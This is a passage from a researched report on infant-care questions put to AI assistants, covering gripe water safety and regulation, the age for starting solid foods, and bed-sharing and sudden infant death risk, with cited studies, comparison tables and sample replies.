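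Sugar can damage a baby's first teeth as they come through. Alcohol is a more serious worry. Most brands no longer contain it, and Adhisivam found this was true of most Indian ones, but a label that doesn't list alcohol doesn't prove there is none. In October 2026 an American company recalled one lot of a gripe water for sleep after government tests found 8.3% ethanol (ordinary drinking alcohol) and smaller amounts of methanol and isopropanol, which are more toxic. The label listed none of them. The recall notice, FDA's *Pacific Health Sciences Voluntarily Recalls One Lot of Babies' Magic Tea Brand* (2026), mentions no reports of harm. If the percentage is by volume, a 5 ml spoonful contains about 0.33 g of ethanol. Relative to body weight, giving that to a 4 kg baby is like giving a 70 kg adult two fifths of a standard American drink. Six spoonfuls in a day would be equivalent to about two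 and a half drinks.

Some bottles of gripe water have also contained germs. In 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes severe diarrhoea, in an apple-flavoured brand after a six-week-old in Minnesota fell ill. The FDA's *Warning about Baby's Bliss Gripe Water* says shops and websites had sold about 17,600 bottles. Adhisivam cites the case of a nine-month-old girl who went into septic shock from a bacterial infection after drinking gripe water.

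In a third American recall, in 2019, an ingredient had failed to dissolve and a one-week-old had trouble swallowing. The company's notice, published by the FDA as *Kingston Pharma, LLC Issues Voluntary Recall of All Lots*, said the product should not be considered hazardous. But the FDA put the recall in Class I, its most serious category, and it covered 138,752 bottles, according to RegDataLab's *F-1171-2019 Class I Terminated* (2019).

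Three recalls in nineteen years do not show that a typical bottle of gripe water is dangerous. But recalls happen only when someone notices a problem, and countries differ in how carefully they check.

### How four countries control it

Nigeria's medicines regulator, NAFDAC, bars the sale of any drug it has not registered. Its regulations cover drugs in general and don't mention gripe water. The table compares this with the position in the UK, the US and India.

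| Country | How parents get gripe water | Checks before sale |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Woodward's is a licensed medicine for wind in babies up to one year | The regulator approves the recipe, doses and age limits |
| US | As a dietary supplement | The FDA does not approve supplements, but can act when a problem emerges |
| India | Over the counter, in varying recipes | Drug regulators had not approved it for infants, Jain and colleagues wrote in 2015 |
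| Nigeria | Over the counter or on prescription | NAFDAC must register a product that counts as a drug |

In 1993, the US banned Woodward's gripe water as an unapproved drug. Manufacturers took out the alcohol and sold their products as supplements or herbal remedies instead. Parents in the US may therefore be buying a product that has had less scrutiny than the British version, even though the FDA seems stricter.

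The British licence for gripe water covers "distress associated with wind", not colic, and doesn't mean that British clinicians recommend it. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, does not recommend gripe water for colic, because its benefit is disputed and preparations of this kind are poorly standardised. PrescQIPP's *Management of infantile colic* (2022), a bulletin for the National Health Service, put annual spending on gripe water, simethicone and lactase drops at £250,088 in England, Wales and Scotland, and encouraged prescribers to stop prescribing them. That advice concerns what a health service should pay for, which is a different decision from the one facing a parent who has already spent a few pounds on a bottle.

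Large private hospitals in India give parents conflicting advice about gripe water on their websites. Medanta's *Gripe Water for Babies* rules it out before four weeks of age under any circumstances, while Fortis Healthcare gives a dose for babies from two weeks. The UK licence also excludes babies under one month, the age at which the Kenyan mothers were most likely to give it.

Nigeria requires herbal medicines to be registered, but Oshikoya and colleagues wrote in 2009 that NAFDAC had registered only a few of those in circulation. NAFDAC's *Public Alert No. 035/2023* (2023) relayed a warning from Abu Dhabi about Indian-made baby drops that contained too much diethylene glycol, an industrial chemical that can destroy the kidneys. The drops were not gripe water, but an assistant advising a family in Lagos has good reason to ask for the registration number on the bottle they are using.

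### The bottle, the dose and the baby

A parent who asks "Is gripe water safe?" has not yet given an assistant enough to go on. It needs the brand and country, the ingredients, how much the baby has and how often, and the baby's age. The answers can lead to quite different advice:

- A three-month-old in Leeds has one spoonful of Woodward's after some feeds. This is within the licence and unlikely to hurt her. Her parents can carry on or stop, and should throw the bottle away 14 days after opening it.
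- A two-week-old has the same product at the same dose. His parents should stop, because the licence excludes babies of his age.
- An aunt has brought a bottle from abroad, and nobody at home can read the label. The baby should not have any until someone can establish what is in it.
- A mother in Ohio has a bottle from the lot recalled in October 2026. She should stop using it, and call a poison centre or doctor if her baby has had some.

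The assistant also has to ask about the crying, because what the parent calls colic may be something else. In Lagos, 37% of the mothers who said they knew about colic counted refusing feeds among its signs, 7% counted fever and 3% loose stools. Oshikoya and colleagues warn that these can be signs of malaria, sepsis or another life-threatening infection. The Iranian researchers excluded babies with fever, vomiting, bloody stools or poor growth from their colic trial. A baby with any of these signs needs a medical examination. Fever in a baby under three months is urgent, as are limpness, green vomit, a swollen belly, and a cry that sounds weak or very different from usual. Crying that first becomes a problem after four months doesn't fit colic.

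If the crying does sound like colic, an assistant can suggest things other than gripe water. A 1998 review, *Effectiveness of treatments for infantile colic*, found that advice to reduce stimulation helped, but advice to carry and hold the baby more did not seem to reduce crying. Parents who feel overwhelmed can put the baby down on his back in a cot and leave the room for a few minutes. They must never shake him, and an assistant should tell them so even if they asked only about gripe water.

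### Should an assistant let it pass?

Some clinicians would object that this is too lenient. If nobody has shown that gripe water works, an assistant that says "you can carry on" lends its authority to a product that costs money and could delay a diagnosis. It may also teach parents that normal crying needs medicine. Jain and colleagues want health workers to correct mothers' beliefs about gripe water before the baby is born. There is some sign that parents listen, since 61% of the mothers in the team's survey who didn't give it said a doctor had advised against it.

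Others would reply that forbidding a low-risk custom makes parents trust the assistant less, and it may need that trust when they are using something more dangerous. In Lagos, for example, mothers had used 183 herbal medicines for colic, 13 of them made with naphthalene, the chemical in some mothballs. Naphthalene can destroy a baby's red blood cells, and a baby who has swallowed it needs emergency care. A mother who has just been lectured about gripe water may not mention what other remedies she has at home. None of the surveys measured whether this happens, so the reply rests on a plausible guess about behaviour, whereas the worry about delayed diagnosis has at least some support from the Lagos mothers' answers.

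The objection is right about assistants that reassure a parent without giving the evidence. It is less convincing when the assistant tells her plainly that gripe water is unproven, that colic will pass without it, and which signs mean she should see a doctor. She then knows what a clinician would want her to know and can decide for herself whether to finish the bottle. The assistant should not defer to her in the same way if the baby is a newborn, the bottle is unlabelled or the product contains alcohol, because the possible harm is serious and the likely benefit is no greater.

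## The age for first solid foods

Health bodies agree that young breastfed babies don't need water, but they disagree about when babies should start solid foods, so a parent who follows one official guideline can go against another.

Current recommendations fall into three groups. WHO (2023), India and China give an exact age of six completed months. The AAP, Australia and the NHS's *Your baby's first solid foods* recommend starting at about six months. ESPGHAN, Japan and Germany give a range. The German advice appears in *Reif für Beikost!* (2023), training slides from Gesund ins Leben, the country's official network for advising young families.

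| Who advises | Date | Wording on the starting age |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | 2023 | at 6 months (180 days) |
| China | 2022 | from 6 full months |
| India | 2024 | soon after six months of age |
| AAP (US) | undated | at about 6 months of age |
| NHS (UK) | reviewed February 2026 | around 6 months old |
| Australia | 2012 | at around 6 months |
| Castenmiller and colleagues, for EFSA | 2019 | most infants need solids from around 6 months |
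| ESPGHAN | 2026 | not before 17 completed weeks or beyond 26 |
| Gesund ins Leben (Germany) | 2023 | start of the 5th month at the earliest, start of the 7th at the latest |
| Japan | 2019 | at around 5 to 6 months |

The Chinese, German and Japanese wordings are translations. EFSA's line describes what babies need and is not a recommendation. Gesund ins Leben partly updated its guidance in 2024, but its advice on age dates from 2016.

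ESPGHAN gives a range but also wants mothers to breastfeed exclusively or predominantly for about six months, so the range shouldn't be read as advice to start at its lower end. The German wording is also easy to misread. A baby born on 1 January enters her fifth month on 1 May, when she is four months old. An assistant that translates "5th month" as "five months" makes the earliest date a month too late. Translating "7th month" as "seven months" is worse, because it would tell parents that they can wait until seven months, which none of these bodies advises.

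The dispute is therefore only about babies between 17 and 26 weeks old. German advice allows a 20-week-old to start solids, but WHO's and India's does not. The British position is less clear because the NHS doesn't define "around". In its *Complementary Feeding Statement*, the British Dietetic Association (BDA) accepts that some babies may start after four months, but never before 17 weeks, if they are ready and their parents have consulted a health professional.

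### Official advice in a grandmother's day

In 1974 a British government working party strongly discouraged solids before four months. Doctors were seeing overweight babies and babies with dangerously high blood sodium, and they blamed early cow's milk, badly mixed formula and early solids. But in a 1975 survey, 85% of babies had eaten solids before three months, and in 1980 the figure was still 55%, according to *Feeding in the First Year of Life*, a 2018 review by the UK's Scientific Advisory Committee on Nutrition.

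A WHO and UNICEF meeting in 1979 concluded that fully breastfed babies should not need other food before about four to six months. British advisers recommended the same range in 1994, and told parents not to give eggs, nuts or wheat before six months.

WHO then commissioned a review that compared six months of exclusive breastfeeding with three to four months. It found 16 studies, only two of them randomised trials, both from low-income settings. In 2001 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states set policy, moved the recommendation to six months. Sweden and the Netherlands adopted it but let breastfed babies have small tastes from four months, as long as these didn't replace milk. Britain's advisers also endorsed it in 2001 but asked for some flexibility, because mothers had "many valid personal, social and economic reasons" for starting earlier. The government changed its policy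 in 2003.

A grandmother in Leeds who had her children in the late 1990s and says "four months, but no egg yet" may be repeating her clinic's advice almost exactly. One who started solids at six weeks in 1975 was going against official advice but doing what most mothers around her did. An assistant can ask when and where the grandmother had her children. The parent can then explain to her that the advice has changed, which is easier to hear than that she was wrong.

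Baby food labels may also support starting solids early. In the EU, they can carry the words "from four months", according to *Timing of Complementary Feeding, Growth, and Risk of Non-Communicable Diseases*. EFSA's *Age to start complementary feeding of infants* explains that the European Commission had asked for EFSA's 2019 opinion to help it choose an age for these labels. The opinion did not settle on one.

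### Infection and breast milk

The main argument for waiting until six months is that it protects babies from infection. Kramer and Kakuma's Cochrane review, updated in 2012, compared babies fed only breast milk for six months with babies who started other foods alongside it at three or four months. *Complementary Feeding*, ESPGHAN's position paper (Fewtrell, Bronsky and colleagues, 2017), summarises the results of the review's 23 studies. Waiting did not slow growth or affect allergy. The finding most relevant to richer countries was that babies who waited had 0.61 times the odds of a gut infection, with a plausible range of 0.41 to 0.93. If ten in every hundred babies in the comparison group had an infection, about six in every hundred of those who waited would have one.

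This figure comes from PROBIT, a trial in Belarus with more than 17,000 mothers. The researchers randomly assigned hospitals and clinics to a breastfeeding support programme or to their usual care. They did not assign mothers to three or six months of exclusive breastfeeding, so the 0.61 compares mothers who stopped at different times for their own reasons. Those who continued longer may also have protected their babies in other ways. The comparison babies had other food or drink from three months, which is earlier than any current guideline allows, and under WHO's definition that could have been formula. PROBIT is decent evidence for breast milk, but it hardly tests the effect of giving a five-month-old a few spoonfuls of purée.

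WHO's 2023 guideline drew on nine trials and 189 observational studies, but they added little certainty. Four trials compared starting iron-fortified foods at four months or earlier with starting at six months, and found no difference in length or weight. Observational studies linked starting before six months to both underweight (1.29 times the odds) and overweight or obesity (1.34 times the odds). Early solids might cause underweight in some places and overweight in others. But parents may also offer food sooner to a baby who seems thin or always hungry, and SACN found that rapid weight gain came before early solids in most studies that followed babies over time. WHO's panel thought the benefit of waiting until six months was small and uncertain. It worried most about poor areas, where early foods replace breast milk and are less nourishing.

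The argument is weaker for formula-fed babies, because they have no breast milk for solids to displace. WHO's 2001 recommendation didn't consider when these babies should start solids. By 2017 only one randomised trial had tested this, in 147 mostly formula-fed babies. Whether they started at three to four months or at six made no difference to their growth, body composition or nutrient intake in the first year. The NHS nevertheless gives the same age for breastfed and formula-fed babies.

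### Iron

Babies are born with a store of iron that they use up as they grow, and authorities disagree about how long it lasts. Verbraucherzentrale Sachsen's *Ernährungsfahrplan für das erste Lebensjahr* (2025), a leaflet from a German consumer advice centre, says the store runs out between the fifth and sixth month. SACN concluded that the store and the iron in breast milk together last a healthy full-term baby for six months. Both may be right about different babies, since some run low sooner than others. Castenmiller and colleagues list the exclusively breastfed babies most at risk: those whose mothers had low iron, whose umbilical cord was clamped within a minute of birth, who were born early or small, or who are growing very fast.

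A trial in Iceland assigned mothers to breastfeed exclusively for four months or for six, and 100 of them completed the trial. At six months, the babies who had started solids at four months had larger iron stores, but they were no less likely to be iron deficient or anaemic, and the two groups grew equally well. Starting solids earlier might still prevent some anaemia, because 100 babies are too few to detect a modest effect where anaemia is uncommon.

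Parents and clinicians can also protect a baby's iron levels without starting solids early. Midwives can help by waiting before they clamp the cord. The AAP advises giving exclusively breastfed babies 1 mg of iron per kilogram of body weight a day from the four-month check-up, so it can still recommend starting solids at six months. WHO warns that early foods, even fortified ones, do not adequately prevent iron-deficiency anaemia in babies at high risk.

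The first food also matters. A 6 kg baby on the AAP's dose gets 6 mg of iron a day, while 30 g of carrot purée contains about 0.1 mg. According to the AAP, the solid foods of more than 95% of breastfed American babies don't supply enough iron. A parent who starts solids at four months for the iron, then offers only carrot and apple for six weeks, adds very little iron to the baby's diet. The iron argument for starting at four months is much stronger if the first foods are meat, lentils or fortified cereal.

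### Peanut and egg

Two British trials overturned the old advice to delay allergenic foods. LEAP enrolled 640 babies aged 4 to 10 months who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both, and randomly assigned them to eat peanut regularly or avoid it until they were five. By then, 17.2% of the children assigned to avoid peanut were allergic to it, compared with 3.2% of those assigned to eat it. But the babies were nearly eight months old on average when they joined, so LEAP doesn't show that peanut has to be introduced before six months.

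EAT tested earlier feeding in 1,303 babies from the general population who had been exclusively breastfed for at least three months. Half were assigned to start six allergenic foods early: peanut, egg, cow's milk, sesame, white fish and wheat. The others followed UK advice. Babies typically had their first food at 16 weeks in the early group and 24 weeks in the other.

The result depends on which babies are counted. In the intention-to-treat analysis, which counted all babies in the group they were assigned to, 5.6% of the early group and 7.1% of the other group developed an allergy to at least one of the foods, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the per-protocol analysis, which counted only babies whose families kept to the plan, the figures were 2.4% and 7.3%, and none of the early group was allergic to peanut. But only about two in five families in the early group managed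 to feed their babies enough of the foods. The foods may protect babies who eat enough of them, or parents may have given up when a baby refused a food or reacted to it, so that the per-protocol figures leave out many of the babies who were becoming allergic. Either way, a health service that gave this advice should expect a result closer to the intention-to-treat figures, because many families would not manage to follow it.

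The EAT trial also lends some support to a grandmother's promise that solids will help the baby sleep. At six months, babies in the early group slept about 17 minutes longer a night and woke slightly less often. The NHS tells parents that solids won't make a baby more likely to sleep through the night, which can be true even if there is a small gain. The parents in the trial also knew which group they were in, which may have biased the result. An assistant can say that any gain is probably small, but it shouldn't say that research has found none.

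SACN judged that there is not enough evidence that introducing peanut or egg before six months prevents more allergy than introducing them at around six months. It also warned that delaying them beyond 6 to 12 months may increase the risk. For most babies, then, the risk of allergy is a reason not to delay these foods, but it only weakly supports starting at four months.

Babies with severe eczema may be an exception. *Clinical variability in complementary feeding counseling in Türkiye* (Karabayır, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) summarises US guidance from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which recommends giving these babies peanut at four to six months, after allergy testing or a specialist's advice. Under this guidance, they may be ready for peanut before the AAP's usual age for any solid food. An assistant therefore has to ask about eczema before it can tell a parent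 whether the exception applies.

Gabryszewski and colleagues reported in 2025 that peanut allergy diagnoses among young children at US paediatric practices had fallen from 0.79% to 0.45% after the guidance changed. The researchers didn't know what the children had eaten, and doctors may have changed how they test. In Melbourne, researchers asked about diet and tested the children themselves. The share of babies who ate peanut in their first year rose from 22% to 86% after Australian advice changed, but allergy fell only from 3.1% to 2.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Early peanut clearly helps babies like those enrolled in LEAP, but how much it changes allergy rates across a whole country is still uncertain.

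### Why the balance differs between places

In a village without clean water or refrigerators, every extra week of breast milk alone protects a baby from food that may carry germs. The baby may also be at higher risk of iron deficiency, but iron drops would deal with that more safely than early porridge. In a German city, a carefully prepared purée is much less likely to cause infection, and parents can easily buy meat or fortified cereal. Peanut allergy also tends to be a bigger concern where it is common, as in Britain and Australia.

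ESPGHAN's documents are inconsistent about where its range applies. Its guidance summary limits the advice mainly to Europe and similar places. *Context Considerations*, from the same campaign, lists 17 to 26 weeks among principles for all infants, "regardless of setting", but then adds that these principles must be adapted to local conditions. An assistant that retrieved only the second document might tell a family in rural Bihar to start solids at 17 weeks. The summary's limit is better founded, because Castenmiller and colleagues' reassuring findings assumed hygienic food.

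### Where the advice agrees

No current guideline supports giving solids before about four months, although the evidence that earlier solids cause harm is weak. By that age a baby's kidneys and gut can handle solids, according to Fewtrell and colleagues' 2017 paper, and the skills needed to eat purée from a spoon usually appear between four and six months.

Honey before the first birthday is a different case, because the danger is well established. Honey can contain spores of *Clostridium botulinum*, which pass harmlessly through most adults. In a baby's gut, the spores can grow and release a toxin that stops nerves from controlling the muscles. Constipation is often the first sign, followed by a weak cry, poor sucking, drooping eyelids and floppiness. The illness is rare, but it can stop a baby breathing. Cooking at home doesn't reliably destroy the spores. NCT, a British charity for parents,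 lists honey among the foods to avoid, and advice in other countries is the same.

In some families, including many in India, a relative puts honey on a newborn's tongue as a blessing. The parents may not think of this as food, so an assistant should ask about honey by name. A baby who has had a taste and seems well will probably be fine, but the parents should watch for signs of infant botulism over the next month and get emergency help if any appear.

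Advice on texture also varies little. Babies who start at four or five months need smooth purée, and ESPGHAN says babies should be eating lumpy food by 8 to 10 months at the latest. The NHS warns against whole nuts and raw carrot or apple, and tells parents to cut grapes into quarters and stay with the baby during meals. Peanut should be given as smooth peanut butter mixed into other food. A bottle should contain only milk, never cereal.

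Most guidelines list signs of readiness for parents to look for, but the lists differ. In Germany, a baby should be able to sit upright with some support, show interest in other people's food and no longer push food out with the tongue. The NHS lists staying in a sitting position, picking up food and bringing it to the mouth, and swallowing it, and expects all three signs together from around six months. Many five-month-olds would meet the German criteria but not the British ones. The signs help parents spot a baby who isn't ready, but they can't show which country's recommended age is right, because each list was written to fit that country's recommendation.

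### What doctors advise and what parents do

Doctors in the same country don't all give the same advice about when to start solid foods. Karabayır and colleagues surveyed 300 paediatric physicians in Türkiye between September and December 2024. Türkiye's health ministry recommends starting at six months. The country's society of paediatric gastroenterologists recommends starting at around six months, but no earlier than four months and no later than six and a half.

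| Age advised for first solids | Babies without allergy | Babies with allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4 months | 0% | 0.3% |
| 4 months | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 5 months | 6.0% | 10.3% |
| 6 months | 87.7% | 75.0% |
| After 6 months | 4.6% | 9.6% |

The disagreement was wider over babies with allergic conditions, with some doctors advising an earlier age than for other babies and others a later one. Of the doctors who gave an age for peanut, 71% advised waiting until after 12 months, even though "allergic" here meant having a condition such as eczema, not a confirmed food allergy. Many of these babies are the kind LEAP found to benefit most from eating peanut earlier. The survey spread through doctors' WhatsApp groups, so its percentages may not hold for the whole country. Still, a parent whose assistant contradicts the paediatrician on peanut can't assume that the assistant is wrong.

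Many parents start solid foods earlier than doctors advise. In a 2018 national survey in Türkiye, 40.5% of breastfed babies aged four to five months were already eating solid or semi-solid food. Across low- and middle-income countries, 29% of babies under six months have had solids, with 19% in South Asia and 48% in Latin America. In the US, 10% of babies between 2016 and 2022 started before they were four months old, according to Healio's *1 in 10 US infants introduced to complementary foods too early* (2024). The American Academy of Pediatrics puts the share as high as a third, but its figure includes drinks.

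In Portsmouth, 54% of the parents whom Helps and colleagues surveyed had waited until 24 weeks to start solids. Those who had asked a health visitor were about twice as likely to wait. Early starters more often chose infant cereal as the first food (39% compared with 20%). WHO's panel suggested other reasons for starting early: parents may worry that breast milk isn't enough or want to show that their baby is advanced, many mothers go back to work within weeks, and companies market foods for babies under six months.

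Advice on social media is more uniform than official advice. *Quality and accuracy of complementary feeding information on Instagram* (Rafter, Proctor and colleagues, 2026) examined 103 English-language posts that gave a starting age, and 93.2% of them gave six months. The researchers used WHO's age as their only standard of accuracy, so a post that correctly explained Germany's official range would have counted as inaccurate.

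### Two replies to one question

Suppose a mother writes: "My daughter is four months and three weeks old and watches us eat. My mother-in-law says she should have started solids by now. Is she right?" The baby was born at full term, is breastfed and is growing well. If the family lives in Germany, an assistant could reply:

> Your mother-in-law is right that your daughter can start now, but she doesn't have to. German advice is to begin between four and six months. She should be able to hold her head steady, sit with a little support and keep food in her mouth without pushing it out with her tongue, because watching you eat isn't enough to show she's ready. If she can't do these yet, you can keep giving her milk and try again in a week or two. When you start, you can give her a few spoonfuls of smooth purée and carry on breastfeeding. She should have something with iron early on, such as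 vegetables with finely puréed meat, or lentils if you don't eat meat. You don't need to delay well-cooked egg. If she has severe eczema or has ever reacted to a food, you should talk to her doctor now about egg and peanut, because waiting a long time could raise her risk of allergy. She shouldn't have whole nuts, or honey before her first birthday.

For a family in rural India, the reply could be:

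> I would wait about five more weeks, until she has completed six months, which is the advice in India. Your milk is enough for her until then, and food or water that isn't clean could give her diarrhoea. Babies often watch people eat before they need food. If she stops gaining weight or seems weak or pale, she should go to the health centre now, and you should ask there whether she needs iron drops. At six months, she can start soft, thick, mashed food two or three times a day while you keep breastfeeding. Khichdi with plenty of dal is a good choice, and so are egg, fish or well-mashed meat if your family eats them. Her food should be freshly cooked, prepared and fed with washed hands, and given with a clean bowl and spoon, not a bottle. She shouldn't have whole nuts, or any honey before her first birthday, even a taste as a blessing. Health workers used to tell mothers to start at four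 months, so your mother-in-law may be remembering that advice. She could help by preparing the first meals.

The two replies differ in the starting date, the reason for it, and the advice on hygiene and iron. Both recommend continued breastfeeding, a first food with iron, and soft textures, and both rule out honey. Which reply applies depends on where the baby lives, not on the family's origin. If the mother-in-law has come from Bihar to stay with her son's family in Munich, the baby can start now if she is ready, because she has Munich's water and paediatricians. Her first food can still be khichdi, as long as it is puréed until smooth.

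## Sharing a bed with a baby

In the US and the UK, 20–25% of babies under three months spend at least part of any given night in bed with a parent. This figure comes from *Bedsharing and Breastfeeding* (Blair, Ball and colleagues, 2019), a protocol for clinicians from the Academy of Breastfeeding Medicine, an international doctors' association. Far more do so occasionally. The Lullaby Trust, a British charity that works to prevent sudden infant deaths, surveyed over 3,400 new parents (Salmon, 2023, *Safer Sleep Week*). Nine in ten had slept with their baby at some point, and more than 40% had fallen asleep with the baby on a sofa or armchair.

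Here, bed-sharing means that a baby and an adult sleep in the same bed, room-sharing means that the baby sleeps in the parents' room on a separate surface, and co-sleeping means that they sleep on any shared surface, including a sofa. The AAP also counts sharing a sofa or chair as "bed sharing", so an assistant that combines American and British figures without checking the definitions may compare different things.

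### What it means to families

Many parents share a bed because it makes night feeds easier and lets them sleep. Some have nowhere else to put the baby, and others want the baby close in case of an earthquake or gunfire.

In Japan, mothers usually sleep beside their babies. Shimizu, Park and Greenfield (2014), in *Infant sleeping arrangements and cultural values among contemporary Japanese mothers*, analysed posts by 51 mothers on parenting forums. They expected sleeping apart to have become more common as Japan grew richer and more women took jobs, but mothers slept close to their babies as often as in the 1960s. One mother wrote that her baby would sleep well because being near her felt secure. But the mothers' practices did not always match their values, and some who slept beside their babies also wanted them to be more independent.

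The Japanese word *soine* means sleeping alongside someone, whether or not they share bedding. Some mothers used it for sharing one futon (a sleeping mat) and others for sleeping on two laid side by side. In the early 1960s, 90% of Japanese babies aged three to four months slept in their mother's room, but in a subsample of families with two children, only 10% of the babies slept in their parents' bedding. An assistant that translates *soine* as "bed-sharing" may warn a mother about something she doesn't do.

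In a more recent paper, *Practices and Awareness Regarding an Infant's Sleep Environment among Japanese Caregivers*, Himemiya-Hakucho, Taketani and colleagues (2024) surveyed 254 caregivers in one prefecture. About half put the baby to sleep on bedding made for adults, and 89% of those (about 44% of the whole sample) always shared it with the baby. More than half of those who shared the bedding also shared an adult quilt. The researchers recruited through flyers at clinics and childcare centres, so the percentages may not hold for Japan as a whole.

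Japan recorded only 9.1 cases of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, the death of a baby that remains unexplained after a full investigation) per 100,000 births in 2021. This low rate does not show that Japanese bed-sharing is safe, because since 2005 Japanese doctors have not been able to diagnose SIDS without an autopsy, and some SIDS deaths probably appear in the statistics as "unspecified".

Māori families in New Zealand also value closeness at night, but until recently they had the highest SIDS rate in the world. The Academy's protocol attributes this to high rates of smoking combined with bed-sharing. In a New Zealand study it cites, babies who shared a bed with a mother who smoked had 4.55 times the odds of sudden death, while those whose mothers didn't smoke had no detectable extra risk. Bed-sharing is also common in Sweden, which has few such deaths, so the conditions in the bed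 matter a great deal. It is harder to tell whether any risk remains once the known hazards are gone.

### Two analyses of the deaths

The evidence comes from case-control studies, because researchers can't randomly assign babies to a shared bed or a cot and compare death rates. Researchers ask the parents of babies who died how the baby was sleeping, ask the parents of similar living babies about a comparable sleep, and calculate an odds ratio. Because these deaths are rare, an odds ratio of 5 means roughly five times the risk.

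Carpenter and colleagues (2013) pooled individual records from five datasets in Europe and New Zealand, covering 1,472 deaths and 4,679 living babies. Among breastfed babies whose parents didn't smoke and whose mothers hadn't been drinking or taking drugs, those under three months had 5.1 times the odds of dying if they slept in their parents' bed rather than on their backs in a cot beside it (plausible range 2.3 to 11.4). The odds ratio was 8.3 at two weeks old and 1.0 after three months (range 0.3 to 3.0).

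*Bed-Sharing in the Absence of Hazardous Circumstances* (Blair, Sidebotham and colleagues, 2014) combined two English studies, one from 1993–96 and one from 2003–06, and sorted the babies who had slept with an adult by the most serious hazard present.

| How the baby slept | Babies who died | Living babies | Odds ratio (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not with an adult | 255 | 1,173 | 1 (comparison group) |
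| With an adult on a sofa or chair | 33 | 7 | 18.3 (7.1–47.4) |
| In bed beside an adult who had drunk more than two units of alcohol | 29 | 12 | 18.3 (7.7–43.5) |
| In bed beside an adult who smoked | 59 | 63 | 4.0 (2.4–6.8) |
| In bed with none of these hazards | 24 | 131 | 1.1 (0.6–2.0) |

The last row combines young and older babies, which hides a possible risk to the young ones. Of those 24 deaths, 23 were of babies under 98 days old. In that age group the odds ratio was 1.6, with a range of 0.96 to 2.7, which just misses statistical significance but doesn't show that there is no risk. Among older babies there was one death, and bed-sharing without these hazards appeared protective. The two teams agree that any added risk is concentrated in roughly the first three months. They differ on its size, though their ranges overlap slightly.

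Part of the gap comes from the comparison groups. Carpenter and colleagues compared bed-sharing with a cot in the parents' room. Blair and colleagues included babies who slept in another room, which is itself riskier, in their comparison group. When Blair and colleagues allowed for this, their ratio for bed-sharing without hazards across all ages rose from 1.1 to 1.6 (range 0.9 to 3.2). The Academy objects in its protocol that Carpenter and colleagues magnified the risk by using an unusually safe comparison group. This objection seems unfair, because the AAP tells parents to use a cot beside the bed, and that is the realistic alternative for most parents.

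Missing data are a better reason for doubt. Three of Carpenter and colleagues' five datasets had no information on the mother's drug use or on her alcohol use in the past day, so the team estimated the missing answers statistically. If some mothers they treated as sober had been drinking, the analysis would have attributed the risk from alcohol to bed-sharing. The team checked the original records of the deaths in the key group and reported that neither alcohol nor drugs had contributed, although most of those records didn't cover the mother's drinking in the last day. Using only complete records gave a ratio of 5.6, but its range of 1.6 to 20.3 shows how little data there was. Blair and colleagues didn't need to fill such gaps, and they knew which adult had slept next to the baby. But their larger study had no data on recent drug use, so some of the families they classed as "no hazard" may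 have included a parent who had recently used drugs.

Deaths on sofas explain less of the difference than one might expect. Carpenter and colleagues didn't count sofa-sharing as bed-sharing, so those deaths can't have inflated their figure.

In one published criticism of the paper, UNICEF UK (2013) appears to have misread the overall odds ratio of 2.7. It took the figure to be an average that included smokers, and inferred that the ratio for non-smokers must be considerably lower. The abstract is ambiguous, but the paper gives 2.7 as the ratio for breastfed babies with no other risk factor.

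Together, the two analyses suggest some added risk in the first three months, even in a careful household, and no clear added risk after that. How far this applies outside the West is uncertain. *Cultural variation in factors associated with sudden infant death during sleep* found that 69.3% of the articles it reviewed came from America and Europe, and only 17.4% from Asia.

### How large is the risk?

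Carpenter and colleagues estimated that 0.08 in every 1,000 babies in the lowest-risk group would die of SIDS if they slept in a cot in the parents' room, and 0.23 in every 1,000 if they shared the bed. The difference is one extra death for roughly every 6,700 babies who share a bed. If the true ratio between the two risks is 1.6, as Blair and colleagues found after allowing for separate rooms, there would be one extra death for about every 20,000. Both estimates assume that SIDS kills 0.5 in every 1,000 babies in the population, and the number of extra deaths rises or falls with that rate.

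Sharing a bed is much more dangerous when the parents smoke or the mother has been drinking. In Carpenter and colleagues' model, the odds of dying at two weeks old were 65 times as high for a baby who shared a bed with two parents who smoke as for a baby in a cot whose parents don't smoke. If the mother had drunk two or more units of alcohol, the odds rose about 90-fold. These are model estimates for small groups, so the exact multiples are unreliable, but neither research team disputes that the danger is large.

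People can accept these numbers and still draw different conclusions. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether any avoidable risk of losing a baby is worth taking. The Academy weighs that risk against the benefits of breastfeeding, which is associated with a lower risk of SIDS. In one study the protocol cites, mothers who shared a bed had 2.46 times the odds of breastfeeding exclusively compared with mothers who only shared a room. But women who most want to breastfeed are also more likely to share a bed, so bed-sharing may not be the cause of the difference. In the Netherlands, breastfeeding at three months rose from 45% to 52% over roughly the decade in which bed-sharing became much rarer.

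### What the health bodies tell parents

*Sleep-Related Infant Deaths* (Moon, Carlin and Hand, 2022) is the AAP's current policy statement. In it, the AAP says it respects parents' reasons for bed-sharing but is "unable to recommend bed sharing under any circumstances". It advises room-sharing for at least the first six months. The statement expires in mid-2027 unless the AAP renews it.

NICE instead tells clinicians to discuss safer bed-sharing with parents, and its quality standard calls for this at every routine postnatal contact. NICE revised other parts of its postnatal guideline in 2026, but its bed-sharing advice dates from 2021. The Lullaby Trust says on its current page, *The safest place*, that a separate sleep space is safest, but it also advises all parents to prepare their bed in case they fall asleep with the baby. The Academy wants clinicians to give safety advice even to families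 who shouldn't share a bed, because they may do so anyway. Spain and Norway have also stopped advising against bed-sharing where there are no hazards, according to *Bedsharing may partially explain the reduced risk of sleep-related death*.

All four bodies warn against sharing in much the same conditions. The Lullaby Trust's entries below come from its fuller list.

| Condition | AAP | NICE | Lullaby Trust | Academy of Breastfeeding Medicine |
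|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa or armchair | Never | Not to sleep there | Never | Never |
| Alcohol | Anyone impaired | Either parent, two units or more | Anyone in the bed, any amount | Anyone impaired |
| Drugs or medicines | Anything sedating | Recreational drugs, or medicine causing drowsiness | Anything that makes an adult sleepy | Anyone impaired by drugs |
| Smoking | A current smoker, or smoking in pregnancy | Either parent smokes | Anyone in the bed smokes, or smoking in pregnancy | An adult who smokes, or smoking in pregnancy |
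| The baby | Born early or small; any baby under four months | Low birth weight | Born before 37 weeks or under 2.5 kg | Born early or small |

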